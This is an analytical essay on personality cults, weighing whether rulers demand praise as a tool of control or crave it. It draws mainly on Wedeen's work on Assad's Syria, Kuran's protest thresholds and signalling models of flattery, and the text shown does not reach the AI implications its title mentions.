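# Personality cults and demanded submission: a tool of control or a craving, and what follows for AI

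## What is a personality cult, and what could a ruler want from one?

A personality cult is organised public praise and ritual that exalts a living or dead leader far above everyone else. The ancient Egyptians revered their pharaohs as gods, and the Romans kept up cults of their emperors, but the term came into wide use only around 1956, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev condemned the "cult of the individual" that had surrounded his predecessor, Joseph Stalin. In a blog post on the cult of Mao Zedong, the political scientist Xavier Márquez (2012) explains the late date by arguing that leader worship looks like an aberration only to people who profess to be equals, and that it most embarrassed communists, who had made a point of calling one another "comrade".

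Scholars disagree on what counts as a personality cult. Popan, in *The ABC of sycophancy*, a dissertation on the conditions under which cults arise, defines a cult by its praise, which must be excessive in quantity and extravagant in content. The historian Jan Plamper, quoted by Sundahl (2022) in *Personality Cult or a Mere Matter of Popularity?*, requires only "the symbolic elevation of one person much above others". Pisch (2016), in *The Personality Cult of Stalin in Soviet Posters, 1929–1953*, includes mass production in the definition, because a modern cult depends on the means to spread a leader's image over long distances and fill public space with it.

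In *Two Models of Political Leader Cults*, Márquez (2018) makes a more useful distinction between seeing a cult as propaganda that portrays the leader well and seeing it as a set of rituals in which people worship him. The propaganda model treats citizens as spectators of posters and films, and scholars who use it ask whether the message persuades. The ritual model focuses on what citizens do, such as chanting, clapping, bowing or joining a study group on the leader's sayings. Scholars then ask why people take part and what their participation signals to those around them. Márquez wants more attention for the ritual side, because people join in for many reasons and belief is only one of them. He treats the two models as compatible, and in practice they overlap. For example, a printed portrait of the leader is propaganda, but a family that hangs it in the front room because the neighbours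 have hung theirs is also performing a ritual.

Sundahl holds that a cult needs both images and practices, so a politician who is merely popular does not have one. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, had admirers around the world and a flattering public image, but Sundahl does not find the social practices of a cult around her. Sundahl also separates authority from influence. The chef Jamie Oliver campaigned for healthier school lunches and won over a prime minister, yet many British schools kept serving fatty food, and Oliver could not punish them. A ruler can punish people who disobey, so he can demand a display of submission, which is a visible act, such as chanting, bowing or hanging a portrait, that shows a person accepts another's superior rank.

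### Three cults and a puzzle

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 until his death in 2000. Wedeen (2015) records in *Ambiguities of Domination*, first published in 1999, that newspapers and television praised him as the "father", the "gallant knight" and even the country's "premier pharmacist". Syrians had to join staged spectacles in his honour and act as if they revered him.

Stalin led the Soviet Union from 1922 to 1953, though he needed most of the 1920s to defeat his rivals. The typical demand was for applause. Soviet speech transcripts record "stormy and prolonged applause", and Márquez said in an interview with Victoria University of Wellington that the phrase was apparently accurate, because nobody wanted to be the first to stop clapping.

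In North Korea, the personality cult has passed from father to son twice. Kim Il-sung ruled from the founding of the state in 1948 until 1994, his son Kim Jong-il until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong-un has ruled since. Households must hang portraits of the two dead leaders and keep them clean.

Such cults cost a great deal. Pisch's list of Stalin-era posters includes a 1950 design hailing the "Lenin–Stalin Party" with a print run of a million copies, and a 1951 design with a run of 600,000, when the Soviet Union was still rebuilding after the war. Officials kept a small stock of approved images and vetted every artist's work. Syria was far poorer, and according to Middle East Quarterly's review of *Ambiguities of Domination* (2001), Wedeen opens by asking why the regime spent so much of its meagre resources on celebrating Assad.

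The question is hard because the spending did not convince people. According to Wedeen, most Syrians did not believe the official claims about Assad, and neither did many of the people who wrote them. A government that wanted to persuade people to think well of its president could have praised him for something he had done instead of calling him the "premier pharmacist".

Political scientists mostly argue that rulers want praise as a means of control, and that it can work even if the people giving it don't believe what they say. An older tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that rulers crave recognition for its own sake, and will demand praise if they have the power to do so.

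### Wanting a thing for its use and wanting it for itself

To want something instrumentally is to want it because it helps to get something else. To want it terminally is to want it for its own sake, even when it has no further use. Suppose two passengers buy the same ticket for a steam train, one to get to a meeting in the next town and the other out of love for steam trains. Their purchases look identical, but if someone offered them both a lift by car, the first would accept, because the car also goes to the meeting, and the second would refuse, because the point was to ride the train.

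In the control explanation, rulers want a cult because it helps them keep control. Márquez, in *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015), lists three things a dictator gains from one. First, because everyone praises him, nobody knows how much of the support is real, and his opponents cannot find one another. Second, because some people praise him more extravagantly than others, he gets a rough measure of who supports him, which is hard to get when fear makes people lie. Third, some people come to believe the praise. Márquez introduces the list with the words "aside from stroking his vanity", but the craving explanation treats that vanity as the main motive.

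People arguing about personality cults often mix up three questions: what a cult does, what the ruler wants from it, and why humans might have evolved to want such things.

Even proof that personality cults keep rulers in power would not show why rulers want them. A cult may prevent conspiracies when the ruler never intended it as protection, or fail to prevent them when that was his main aim. He may not even have asked for it. In the early years of the People's Republic of China, the party leadership, with Mao's consent, discouraged congratulatory telegrams to him, but local committees sent them anyway because none wanted to be the only one that hadn't.

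Outsiders are bad at reading a ruler's motives, including what he wants from a cult. The American journalist Milton Viorst wrote in 1994, after repeated visits to Damascus, that Assad "shunned the creation of a personality cult".

Among our ancestors, those who received deference may have got more food and raised more children, and natural selection may then have left their descendants with a taste for it. That origin would not make the want instrumental in the person who has it. The taste for sugar probably spread because sugar supplied energy, but someone who reaches for a second slice of cake is not short of energy and does not think he is. The usefulness of deference in the distant past is therefore not evidence for the control explanation, and if anything it makes a terminal want more plausible.

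### Why the same parade fits both explanations

A ruler might hold a yearly parade in which a hundred thousand people march past his balcony carrying his portrait, while officials note who stayed at home. The control explanation is that the parade is meant to affect the marchers, since each sees thousands of others who appear loyal and becomes warier of confiding in a neighbour. The craving explanation is that the parade is meant to satisfy the ruler. In both cases he will punish the absentees, either as a warning to others or because they have insulted him. The size of the crowd doesn't help decide between the explanations. Nor do absurd slogans, since a ruler may demand absurd praise as a test of loyalty or because he has grown used to ordinary praise and wants more.

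A ruler can also have both motives. Rafael Trujillo, dictator of the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, rewarded painters who flattered him. Newspaper columnists who failed to mention his achievements could expect anonymous letters vilifying them, and Márquez (2020), in *The mechanisms of cult production*, reports that Trujillo wrote some of these himself. That suggests his feelings were hurt, but the letters also taught other columnists to mention his achievements. Farrell (2025), who quotes the passage in *Flattery inflation*, concludes that vanity "blends with the logic of the state", though we can't tell from this case how much each motive contributed. The balance may also change over time, since a ruler who begins by using praise as a tool may come to want it for its own sake.

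The sensible question is then how much of the demand would be left if the praise stopped being useful.

### Six tests

Each of the following tests describes circumstances in which a ruler who uses praise as a tool would behave differently from one who craves it. No single test is decisive, and most could misclassify some rulers.

1. Does the demand outlast any threat to the ruler? If praise is a tool for staying in power, he should let the demand slacken once he has no rivals left and no unrest to fear. If he craves praise, security gives him no reason to stop, and he may ask for more because he can now afford it. The difficulty lies in showing that he was secure. Some rulers see plots where there are none, and a country may be quiet because of the cult. Inertia can mislead as well, for Márquez remarks that a cult in full swing "practically runs itself". The telling evidence would be fresh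 effort by the ruler himself after the danger has passed.

2. Does he want praise in private? A compliment without witnesses intimidates nobody else. A ruler for whom praise is only a tool should be indifferent to it among intimates, or tired of it, while one who craves it should enjoy it there and fish for it. Face-to-face flattery may still tell him something about the flatterer, however, so a taste for it is not conclusive. Nor is a distaste for it, because some people crave fame, and fame has to be public.

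3. Must it be sincere? For control, outward compliance will do: insincere cheering hides the opposition from itself as well as sincere cheering does. A ruler who craves esteem needs people to mean it, or needs to think they do, and he has a problem that Wintrobe (2012) describes in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. Neither force nor money can tell him whether the population genuinely worships him. Mao seems to have seen this, since in a remark that Márquez recalled to Victoria University of Wellington he warned the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh not to trust people who told him "Long Live Ho Chi Minh". The prediction changes if what the ruler craves is submission and not esteem. Such a man might take particular pleasure in making people say what they do not believe. Sincerity also has some value for control, because true believers need less watching, so the thing to look for is how much trouble he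 takes over what people privately feel.

4. Is its audience the ruler or other subjects? If the purpose is to keep subjects from combining, the displays belong where subjects will see them, whether or not he is present. If the purpose is to gratify him, he should arrange to see and hear them. Márquez (2020), in *Unscrupulous Flattery*, takes the case of Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006. The government spent millions on statues of Niyazov and used its airwaves to promote his book, and Márquez argues that Niyazov himself was the audience for all this only incidentally. That may be too quick, since a vain man can enjoy the thought of a statue in a square he never visits. The test also misfires for flattery by ministers. They address the ruler on either explanation, because he may be using their words to judge them.

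5. Will he pay for it at a net loss? The loss has to include power as well as money. A ruler who wants praise for the sake of security should cut it back when it begins to endanger him, for instance when flatterers keep bad news from him. (Márquez sees a fair amount of evidence that this happened to Vladimir Putin over the war in Ukraine.) A ruler who craves praise will pay for it as people pay for other pleasures. But people also overpay by mistake. A ruler who never noticed the damage gives only weak evidence of a craving, whereas one who understood it and carried on gives strong evidence.

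6. Does it fade when he has better ways to learn who is loyal? Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, treat the cult as a form of screening, which means setting a costly task so that people reveal what kind of person they are by whether they perform it. Repeating absurd praise is painful for most people who do not believe it, and less so for the loyal and the unscrupulous, both of whom a dictator can employ. If he demands praise for this information, he should lose interest once informers or a long record of service supply it more reliably. If he craves the praise, he should not. Stalin's inner circle shows how the test can go wrong. As Márquez points out, the leading Bolsheviks had already proved their ruthlessness by their deeds, so flattery could teach Stalin nothing more about that, and still it went on. This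 counts against one version of the control explanation. It does not yet establish a craving, because Márquez thinks the flattery had another use, which was to make it harder for those same men to unite against Stalin. To show a craving, the demand would have to survive the loss of that use too.

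## How can praise that nobody believes keep people obedient?

The most detailed answer comes from Syria, where Lisa Wedeen, an American political scientist, first lived in 1985 as a student of Arabic. She returned in 1988, 1992 and 1996. *Acting “As If”* (Wedeen 1998) reports two and a half years of field research and more than a hundred open-ended interviews with officials, dissidents, peasants, sports coaches and poets. Wedeen also studied jokes, cartoons and television comedies, which helped because it was dangerous to answer direct questions about the president.

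One of her sources told her a story about a friend, whom she calls M. A high-ranking officer visited M's regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. The first soldier had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. The second had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand and then light up the earth with his own face. More soldiers described similar dreams. When M's turn came, he saluted and said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged. M explained afterwards that by his mother he had meant his country.

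Wedeen heard this story secondhand, so it is weak evidence that the soldiers said exactly these things, but better evidence of what Syrians thought an officer could demand. Nobody can check a dream, and the officer can hardly have wanted to know what the men had really dreamed. Each soldier had to make up his own tribute on the spot, without a script, and all but M knew how.

Posters of Assad multiplied after the November 1970 coup that brought him to power, but according to *Ambiguities after Asad* (Wedeen, 2000), the more fantastic praise stayed mostly inside the ruling Baath Party until he had survived two threats. In 1982 his forces crushed the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, in the city of Hama, and in 1984 his younger brother Rifaat tried to take power. After that, ordinary Syrians had to learn the language of praise too. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, and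 Wedeen argues that the cult partly replaced them as a means of control.

### What the performances did

Wedeen describes several effects together, which the political scientist Adria Lawrence has separated. The simplest is that the slogans gave people rules for public speech. Syrians knew that repeating them was safe and that straying from them was risky. Shortly after Assad's death in 2000, one of Rifaat's sons went on television to distance himself from his father, who was by then a possible rival to the new president. "We have no father other than Hafiz al-Asad," he said. Viewers had heard Assad called "the father" for years and would have understood which side the son was taking.

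The cult also enforced obedience directly, because joining in was itself an act of obedience. Armies no longer march into battle in step, but they still teach recruits to do it, partly because drill accustoms people to doing as they are told. Syrians who chanted at rallies got the same kind of practice, largely regardless of what they chanted.

The cult also put obedience on show. Crowds held up placards that together formed Assad's face, people signed oaths to him in blood, and shopkeepers displayed his picture in their windows. These displays showed onlookers that the government could get large numbers of people to do such things, and it did not have to arrest anyone to prove it. Lawrence also finds that the cult had an effect like advertising. A soft-drink company does not expect customers to believe that its drink will make them happy and popular, but a billboard on every corner reminds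 them of the name and shows that the company has money to spend. In the same way, a portrait on every wall reminded people who was in charge and how far his power reached.

Complicity is harder to pin down. The best-known illustration is in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), written in communist Czechoslovakia by Václav Havel, a dissident playwright who later became the country's president. Havel imagines a greengrocer who puts a sign in his shop window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer has no particular interest in the workers of the world, but head office sent the sign with the vegetables, and refusing to display it could bring trouble. By displaying it, he shows that he does what the authorities expect and would like to be left alone. Hardly anyone reads the sign. A woman who has just hung a similar slogan in her own office corridor walks past without reading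 it, but she would notice if his were the only shop without one. Each sign therefore adds to the pressure on everyone else to put one up, which makes the greengrocer a small part of the system as well as its victim.

Havel thinks his greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient. The slogan about the workers spares him that shame, because he can tell himself there is nothing wrong with workers uniting. Few of Wedeen's Syrians can have found a similar excuse for calling a former air force officer the country's "premier pharmacist". If Havel is right, slogans work best when they sound decent, because people can then hide their fear from themselves, but Wedeen's account implies that an absurd slogan can work better because it takes away that excuse.

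Finally, Wedeen thinks the constant repetition of slogans and empty gestures tired people out and used up energy they might have put into politics.

### Why it may help that the praise is insincere

If a man says that his president is a capable administrator, a listener cannot tell whether he is obeying or agrees. If he says that the president is the country's premier pharmacist, the listener can rule out agreement and conclude that something made him say it. Wedeen therefore argues that the more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the government could make most people obey most of the time. She sums up the regime's power as the ability to make people "say the ridiculous and to avow the absurd". A review of her book in *Middle East Quarterly* adds that, as a result, the cult weighed most heavily on the Syrians who were most sceptical of it.

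The truth also poses little threat to a cult of this kind. Propaganda that depends on belief can fail when people learn the facts, but Syrians already knew that Assad was not a pharmacist. When his son Bashar took over with a reputation for liking the internet, Wedeen warned that new technology would not necessarily undermine the old system, because the system depended on how people acted, not on what they knew.

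Wedeen recognizes that jokes are a problem for this account. If the cult isolated people by making each of them feel alone in their disbelief, then a joke about Assad that made a whole room laugh should have ended that isolation. She agrees that it did, for as long as the laughter lasted. But the people laughing also reminded one another that they all obeyed. She borrows the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's point that someone who complies with an ironic smile still complies.

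The theory can be tested by how people behave. If it is right, the cult should weaken when people stop performing, whatever they think in private, and it should survive a good deal of private contempt as long as they carry on. Without this test, it would be hard to see what could count against the theory, since belief in the slogans, disbelief and even mockery can all be said to strengthen the ruler.

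### Was it simply fear?

The political scientist Fred Lawson wrote in a review of Wedeen's book that first-time visitors to Damascus noticed clusters of armed men and the huge portraits of Assad above them. The main objection to Wedeen is that the armed men alone kept people obedient. On this view, people chanted because they would suffer if they did not, and the same fear would have kept them just as quiet without a cult.

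There is a good deal of evidence that Syrians feared the authorities. In 2012 and 2013 the political scientist Wendy Pearlman interviewed 200 Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey, when many were talking openly about politics for the first time. *Narratives of Fear in Syria* (Pearlman 2016) reports that fear was a constant theme in their memories of life before 2011. Parents had taught them that the walls had ears. A lawyer told her that one security officer with a notebook could control a town of 20,000 people, because anyone whose name he wrote down was finished. A young man joked that when his family talked at home, they would glance at one another and hope that nobody was from the security services. They had reason to be afraid, because between 1976 and 1982 the authorities had killed, imprisoned or made to disappear tens of thousands of people and had flattened whole sections of Hama.

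Wedeen does not deny any of this, but she holds that explanations based on outright coercion "remain incomplete". Lawrence, too, thinks the objection goes too far. The lawyer's remark about the notebook suggests why. One officer cannot watch 20,000 people, so their obedience depends on what they think he can do and whether they know what would make him write down a name. The cult helped with both by showing them other people obeying and giving them a list of things to do and say. It also made disloyalty easier to spot by giving informers something visible to check, such as whether a shopkeeper had a portrait in his window.

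Another of Pearlman's interviewees, a man from Homs, remembered seeing Assad's picture on his school notebook and in his classroom when he was six, and promising every day to protect the president "with our blood and with our souls". He described this as programming. He and the lawyer were both talking about fear, but the man from Homs had learned it through the cult as a boy, when he probably knew little about Hama.

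Wedeen also argues that obedience held up in the 1990s while torture and imprisonment declined. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who remembered the Hama massacre did not need another one to keep them afraid, and the refugees' stories suggest that the memory lasted. Measuring what the cult added would require comparing Syria with equally brutal governments that had no cult, which fieldwork in a single country cannot do. Pearlman's interviews cannot settle the question either. Most of her refugees were Sunni Muslims who supported the rebellion, and she says that her research does not isolate fear from other influences. Most likely, fear was indispensable, since the title "premier pharmacist" would have been merely funny without the threat of punishment, and the cult made that fear more effective.

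Lawrence has reasonable doubts about two of the effects, complicity and the apathy that weariness is supposed to produce. A man who chants because he is afraid for his children may feel humiliated rather than complicit, and hate the government more for it. It is also unclear why an afternoon of tedious chanting should make someone lose interest in politics rather than give him a grievance. Both effects concern what people thought and felt, and Wedeen's evidence is weaker on that than on what they did and said.

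### Ten people who would like to protest

Why didn't Syrians refuse together, if so many disliked the cult and knew that others did too? The economist Timur Kuran offers an explanation in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and in an earlier article on the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. He starts from preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to publicly express preferences they do not hold.

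In Kuran's account, a woman who praises a leader she despises loses some self-respect, but if she protests, she risks being punished and losing friends. These risks shrink as more people protest, because the police cannot arrest everyone and a dissenter in a crowd is no longer an outcast. She joins the protest once lying seems worse to her than protesting. Her threshold is the number of protesters this takes, so she will protest alone if it is 0 and wait for five others if it is 5.

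Suppose there are ten people, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting. The person with a threshold of 1 now sees one protester and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten are protesting.

If the first person's threshold rises from 0 to 1 and the other nine stay the same, nobody starts. Two people are each waiting for one other person to start, and the other eight are waiting for more than one.

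| Thresholds | Average threshold | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

The average has barely changed, and an opinion poll that everyone answered honestly might find no difference between the groups. In the bottom row, the second person is slightly more cautious, so the first protests alone. M was in much the same position when he gave his answer in front of a regiment and nobody joined in.

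Unanimous public praise can produce the middle row. Suppose the government starts holding a weekly rally where everybody chants the leader's name. Before the rallies, the boldest of the ten would have been one critic among people who mostly kept quiet. Now she would be the only person in the square refusing to chant, and her colleagues would see it. One of Pearlman's refugees described the feeling: "you'd stick out, and nobody would want anything to do with you". If that makes her want one companion before she acts, all ten stay at home. The rally has not changed anyone's opinion of the leader, and it only had to deter her, because the other nine would never have acted first.

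Those nine are chanting too, each for fear of being the only one not chanting, and their chanting helps keep her threshold at 1. The praise therefore sustains itself, even if all ten would be delighted to see it end.

The model is easy to over-use. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so after any revolution people can say that the thresholds must have been in the right order, and after any failure that there must have been a gap. Tom Slee, a writer on technology, complains in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that commentary on the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, left out important parts of the original theories. He mentions one refinement that matters for Syria, which is that a person's threshold may depend more on what her acquaintances do than on what people in a distant city do. A portrait in the shop next door may therefore do more to keep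 her obedient than a parade in the capital.

### Knowing what everyone else knows

If all ten people in the middle row of the table somehow found themselves in the street together, they would stay there, because each would see nine others and nobody's threshold is higher than nine. So the same ten people, with the same opinions and fears, can settle into either no protest or a protest by everybody, depending on what they expect of one another.

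The political scientist Michael Chwe deals with this kind of problem in *Rational Ritual* (2001). When each person wants to act only if the others will, the group needs common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A private letter telling each of the ten that the other nine hate the leader would not be enough, because each would wonder whether the others had received a letter too and, if so, whether they trusted it. An announcement in a square works much better, because each listener can see the others listening. Chwe argues that public ceremonies are good at producing common knowledge for the same reason. He argues that common knowledge also helps explain why people at many gatherings sit in circles facing one another, and why companies pay so much to advertise during broadcasts that everyone knows everyone is watching.

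A rally for Assad made obedience common knowledge. Each person who chanted saw the others chanting and knew that they saw him doing the same. A person in the crowd might be almost certain that the others were pretending, but he saw no sign that they would act differently the next week.

This also explains why the jokes were less dangerous than they looked. When a roomful of people laughed at Assad, it could become common knowledge among them that none of them believed in him. But the thresholds in Kuran's model depend on how many people will act, and someone who laughs among friends can still chant with everybody else in public. The laughter would become dangerous if people laughed in public too.

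Public ceremonies also carry a risk for the ruler. They gather his subjects in one place and ensure that they watch one another, so if a large enough group stops clapping, that becomes common knowledge too. In December 1989, the Romanian authorities assembled a crowd to cheer the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, but part of it began to jeer him on live television. He fled the capital the next day.

### Syria after Hafez al-Assad

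Hafez al-Assad died on 10 June 2000, and the performances continued for his son Bashar. Crowds shouted that they loved Bashar, and women kissed his photograph. Wedeen recorded the captions on the pictures of three Assads that covered the streets. Hafez was "The Leader", his son Basil, who had died in a car crash in 1994, was "The Example", and Bashar was "The Future". Wedeen took the peaceful handover as a sign that the official language still worked.

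Bashar seemed less keen on the cult than his father had been. He reportedly ordered the removal of his picture from all non-governmental buildings, and Wedeen thought at the time that the cult was in decline. She also expected any short-term challenge to him to come from within the elite, because the cult had turned ordinary people away from politics. In her later work she concluded that many Syrians in Bashar's first decade had stopped merely acting as if they supported the system and had come to believe in the comfortable, modern, urban life it seemed to offer. So Syria in those years is not a pure case of praise that nobody meant.

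The challenge came from street protests in March 2011. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt had just driven out their presidents, which gave Syrians a reason to think that others might join them if they protested. Pearlman's interviewees remembered the first demonstrations as the moment when fear became something they could overcome. Wedeen's forecast had covered only the short run, and she had also suggested that market reforms might one day provoke people who lost the state's protection. Still, the uprising fits poorly with the idea that decades of slogans had worn Syrians out.

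The 2011 uprising in Syria fits the threshold account better, and it exposed a weakness in the cult. When a government puts its leader's image everywhere, it gives opponents a way to show defiance that everyone will understand. Protesters in 2011 destroyed statues of Hafez al-Assad. The government put the statues back up and responded to the uprising with violence that grew into a civil war. Wedeen puts the death toll at up to 600,000.

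For most of the war, Bashar's army and the support of Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah kept him in power, not the praise. In late November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive, and on 8 December they took Damascus. Reuters' *Assad ruled Syria with iron fist before defeat in civil war* (2026) attributes the speed of the collapse partly to conflicts elsewhere that distracted his Russian and Iranian allies. Wedeen (2025), in *Forever Has Fallen*, also stresses the allies, along with a demoralised army. Even soldiers who had served the government throughout the war mostly surrendered without much of a fight. Whether a soldier is willing to hold his post depends a great deal on whether he expects the men beside him to hold theirs, so Kuran's model may apply to the army's last days, even though a military offensive set off the collapse.

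The title of Wedeen's essay refers to a slogan. The regime had said that the Assads would rule forever, and Syrians now posted that forever had fallen. They tore down posters of Bashar and toppled statues of his father, Hafez al-Assad. Some freed prisoners did not know that Hafez had died almost 25 years earlier.

### What people said once they could stop

Within days, many Syrians were saying that they had only been pretending. Most people in Qardaha, the Assads' ancestral town, are Alawites, the religious minority to which the family belongs. Residents told The National, in *Anxious about a new oppression fear overshadows joy for Syria's Alawites* (2024), that many Alawites had stopped supporting the government long before but hid it for fear of reprisals. Their grievances included having barely an hour of electricity a day and public salaries of a few dozen dollars a month. One man said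 the government had repressed Alawites even more harshly than others because it regarded them as part of the household. Syria Revisited's *Facebook turns green* collects posts by former loyalists, including one in which a veteran of the Tigers Forces, a pro-government combat unit, apologised for his delusions and wrote that "perhaps we were prisoners of the culture of fear".

Kuran's theory predicts such statements from people who had only pretended to support Assad, but also from people who had supported him sincerely. Criticising him was still dangerous in November 2024. By mid-December it was dangerous to have admired him, so anyone who had been willing to falsify his preferences under the old government had a reason to do it again under the new one. The army's behaviour is better evidence, because soldiers who truly revered Assad would have been more likely to fight for him. But it is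 still ambiguous, since a devoted soldier may surrender when he sees that the war is lost.

Syrians quickly adopted the word *takwi'*, literally "taking a turn", for the sudden U-turns of people who had backed Assad. Syria in Transition's *Inside Syria’s year of rule by hashtag* describes them swapping red flags for green ones overnight. In Allegra Lab's *On Volte-Face (Takwi’)* (2025), Fadi Bardawil finds that they ranged from ordinary people who changed the flag on their social media accounts to members of the old government who offered to reveal its secrets. He considers their motives varied and hard to establish. Some feared revenge or prosecution, and others wanted to save their careers. They all tried to present themselves as bystanders or victims.

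After Bashar al-Assad's fall, actors and former officials made some familiar excuses for their conduct under his rule. The actor Bassam Kousa, who had once called Assad an "elected president", said that the only elections he knew of were the ones held in Syria, according to *Syrian politicians, artists fill the air with repentance* (al-Mahmoud, 2024). The actress Suzan Najm al-Din, who had earlier walked out of an interview when the host asked whether Assad had killed his own people, now said that she had been deceived. A former ambassador said he had stayed in his post to serve the public. Former officials hinted that they had been opposed all along, though the public had not noticed.

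Many of those who had praised Assad most dropped him within hours of his fall. This counts against the argument that years of praise had bound people to him by making them share his guilt, because these people would then have had the most to lose and the strongest reason to defend him. Still, their hurry to excuse themselves suggests that they felt some guilt, since people do not usually rush to excuse what they think was not their fault. Al-Mahmoud reports widespread disdain for the celebrities and officials who had joined in, and quotes a media scholar at the University of Damascus who trusted the public to distinguish people the government had rendered powerless from those who had served its story. Complicity seems to have attached much more to the people who wrote and starred in the praise than to the millions who repeated it, so it is a poor explanation of why the millions obeyed.

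Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had avoided a personality cult when Wedeen wrote in the spring of 2025. A large banner at the entrance to a famous Damascus market called him the leader of the "heroic fighters" but did not show his face. She thinks he had good reason to hold back, since Syrians associate that sort of display with the Assads. Under the Assads, people had known what to say. A British government report of April 2026, in Free Movement's *Syria country policy and information notes* (2026), found that they now had far more room to criticise the authorities but were unsure where the limits lay on subjects such as sectarian tension.

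### What Assad himself wanted

Wedeen's evidence is strong on what Syrians did. A great many performed reverence they did not feel, understood the performance as obedience, and saw in it daily proof that others were obeying too. The evidence is weaker on how much of their obedience the cult caused, because the fear of prison was always present as well. It shows very little about what Hafez al-Assad wanted, because she interviewed people who took part in the cult and some who helped to run it, and none of them could say with authority how he felt about it.

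The timing fits the control explanation, since praise of Hafez al-Assad spread through Syrian society after the revolt in Hama and his brother's bid for power. But it went on through the 1990s, when he had beaten his domestic enemies. He may have kept it up because it took less effort than torture, as the control explanation holds, or because he liked it and no longer had anything to fear, as the craving explanation holds. He said that North Korea under Kim Il-sung had influenced him, which suggests that he knew what a full-scale cult looked like and did not find it repellent, but we can't tell from this what attracted him.

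Much of the cult took place where Assad would never see it, in school notebooks, shop windows and barracks. This suggests that its audience was other Syrians, and it leaves open how much of it he ordered. The largest statue of him in the country stood on a hill above Deir Atiya, a town north of Damascus, until residents toppled it with heavy machinery on the day the government fell. Global Voices' *The fall of symbols* (2025) explains the location by noting that Mohamed Deeb Daboul, who ran Assad's office for decades, was born in the town. That makes the statue look at least as much like a tribute from a subordinate as something Assad demanded.

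The government also kept putting up his image after he died, and rebuilt the statues that protesters had destroyed in 2011. He could no longer enjoy them, so his successors must have had some other reason for wanting them, such as control. But that is evidence about his successors' motives, and he may still have loved every statue that went up while he was alive.

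## Does extravagant flattery show a ruler who is loyal?

Anyone in Deir Atiya could tell from the statue on the hill who ruled Syria. Assad may also have learned something from it about the loyalty of the people who put it there. According to the control explanation, such information is one of the benefits of a cult, but it is useful only if the ruler can trust it.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the ruler's problem the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so the more he threatens them, the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

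Wintrobe illustrates the problem with a story about the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre. He gave their delegates the earliest audience of the day and invited them to private dinners, where some begged him to sing and then applauded at length. Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. They may have enjoyed his music, but they would have behaved the same way if they had hated it.

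### How praise could carry information

A dictator who allows fairly free debate hears honest opinions but also lets his opponents organise. If he silences people instead, he may find out too late that nobody supports him. In *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality*, Márquez argues that extravagant praise gives the dictator a way to gauge support without allowing free debate. He uses the analogy of a dinner party. Every guest says the food is nice, so the host learns more from a guest who asks for a second helping, since it is unpleasant to eat two platefuls of something you dislike. Similarly, a subject who calls the ruler superhuman, or denounces a neighbour for failing to, gives better evidence of support than one who merely keeps quiet.

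Economists call it signalling when people do something burdensome to prove a quality that others cannot see. *The Real Inflation Crisis* (2021), a blog post, quotes an example from the economist Paul Krugman. New recruits at investment banks work extremely long hours, which may produce nothing useful but demonstrate commitment. The signal works only if committed recruits find the hours easier to bear than the others do. If the hours were equally painful for everyone, either all the recruits would work them or none would, depending on the size of the bonus.

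So a ruler who wants to learn from flattery needs to know who finds it easy. Crabtree and colleagues built their screening model around that question. In it, a dictator has posts to fill but cannot tell what his subordinates are like. He invites them to take part in his cult, each decides how far to go, and he makes appointments based on what they do. Taking part is easier for loyal people, who come close to believing what they say, and for unscrupulous people, who do not mind lying if they gain by it.

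Suppose officials who give an absurd public tribute suffer shame and the contempt of friends. Using invented numbers, say the total harm is 1 for a loyal official, 2 for an unscrupulous one and 6 for a principled sceptic. Each of them will give the tribute if the reward is greater than the harm.

| | Loyal official | Unscrupulous official | Principled sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 4 | gains 3, flatters | gains 2, flatters | would lose 2, stays silent |
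| Reward of 7 | gains 6, flatters | gains 5, flatters | gains 1, flatters |
| Reward of 7, tribute twice as absurd | gains 5, flatters | gains 3, flatters | would lose 5, stays silent |

With a reward of 4, the sceptic stays silent, so the ruler can identify him. With a reward of 7, all three flatter the ruler and he learns nothing about their loyalty. If he then demands a tribute twice as absurd, the burden of giving it doubles for each of them and the sceptic goes silent again.

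Threats have the same effect as rewards. If a ruler gives a reward worth 4 for a tribute and does 3 worth of harm to anyone who refuses, the incentive to flatter him is 7, and the sceptic will do it. A frightened sceptic may therefore sound just like a loyal official, so the dictator's dilemma applies to flattery too.

### A use for people who will say anything

The ruler can't tell the loyal official from the unscrupulous one in any of the three rows. Márquez writes in *Unscrupulous Flattery* that he once thought this was a serious problem. Opportunists will flatter as readily as believers if the rewards or punishments are large enough, so he concluded that a cult could at best stop disloyal people from acting together.

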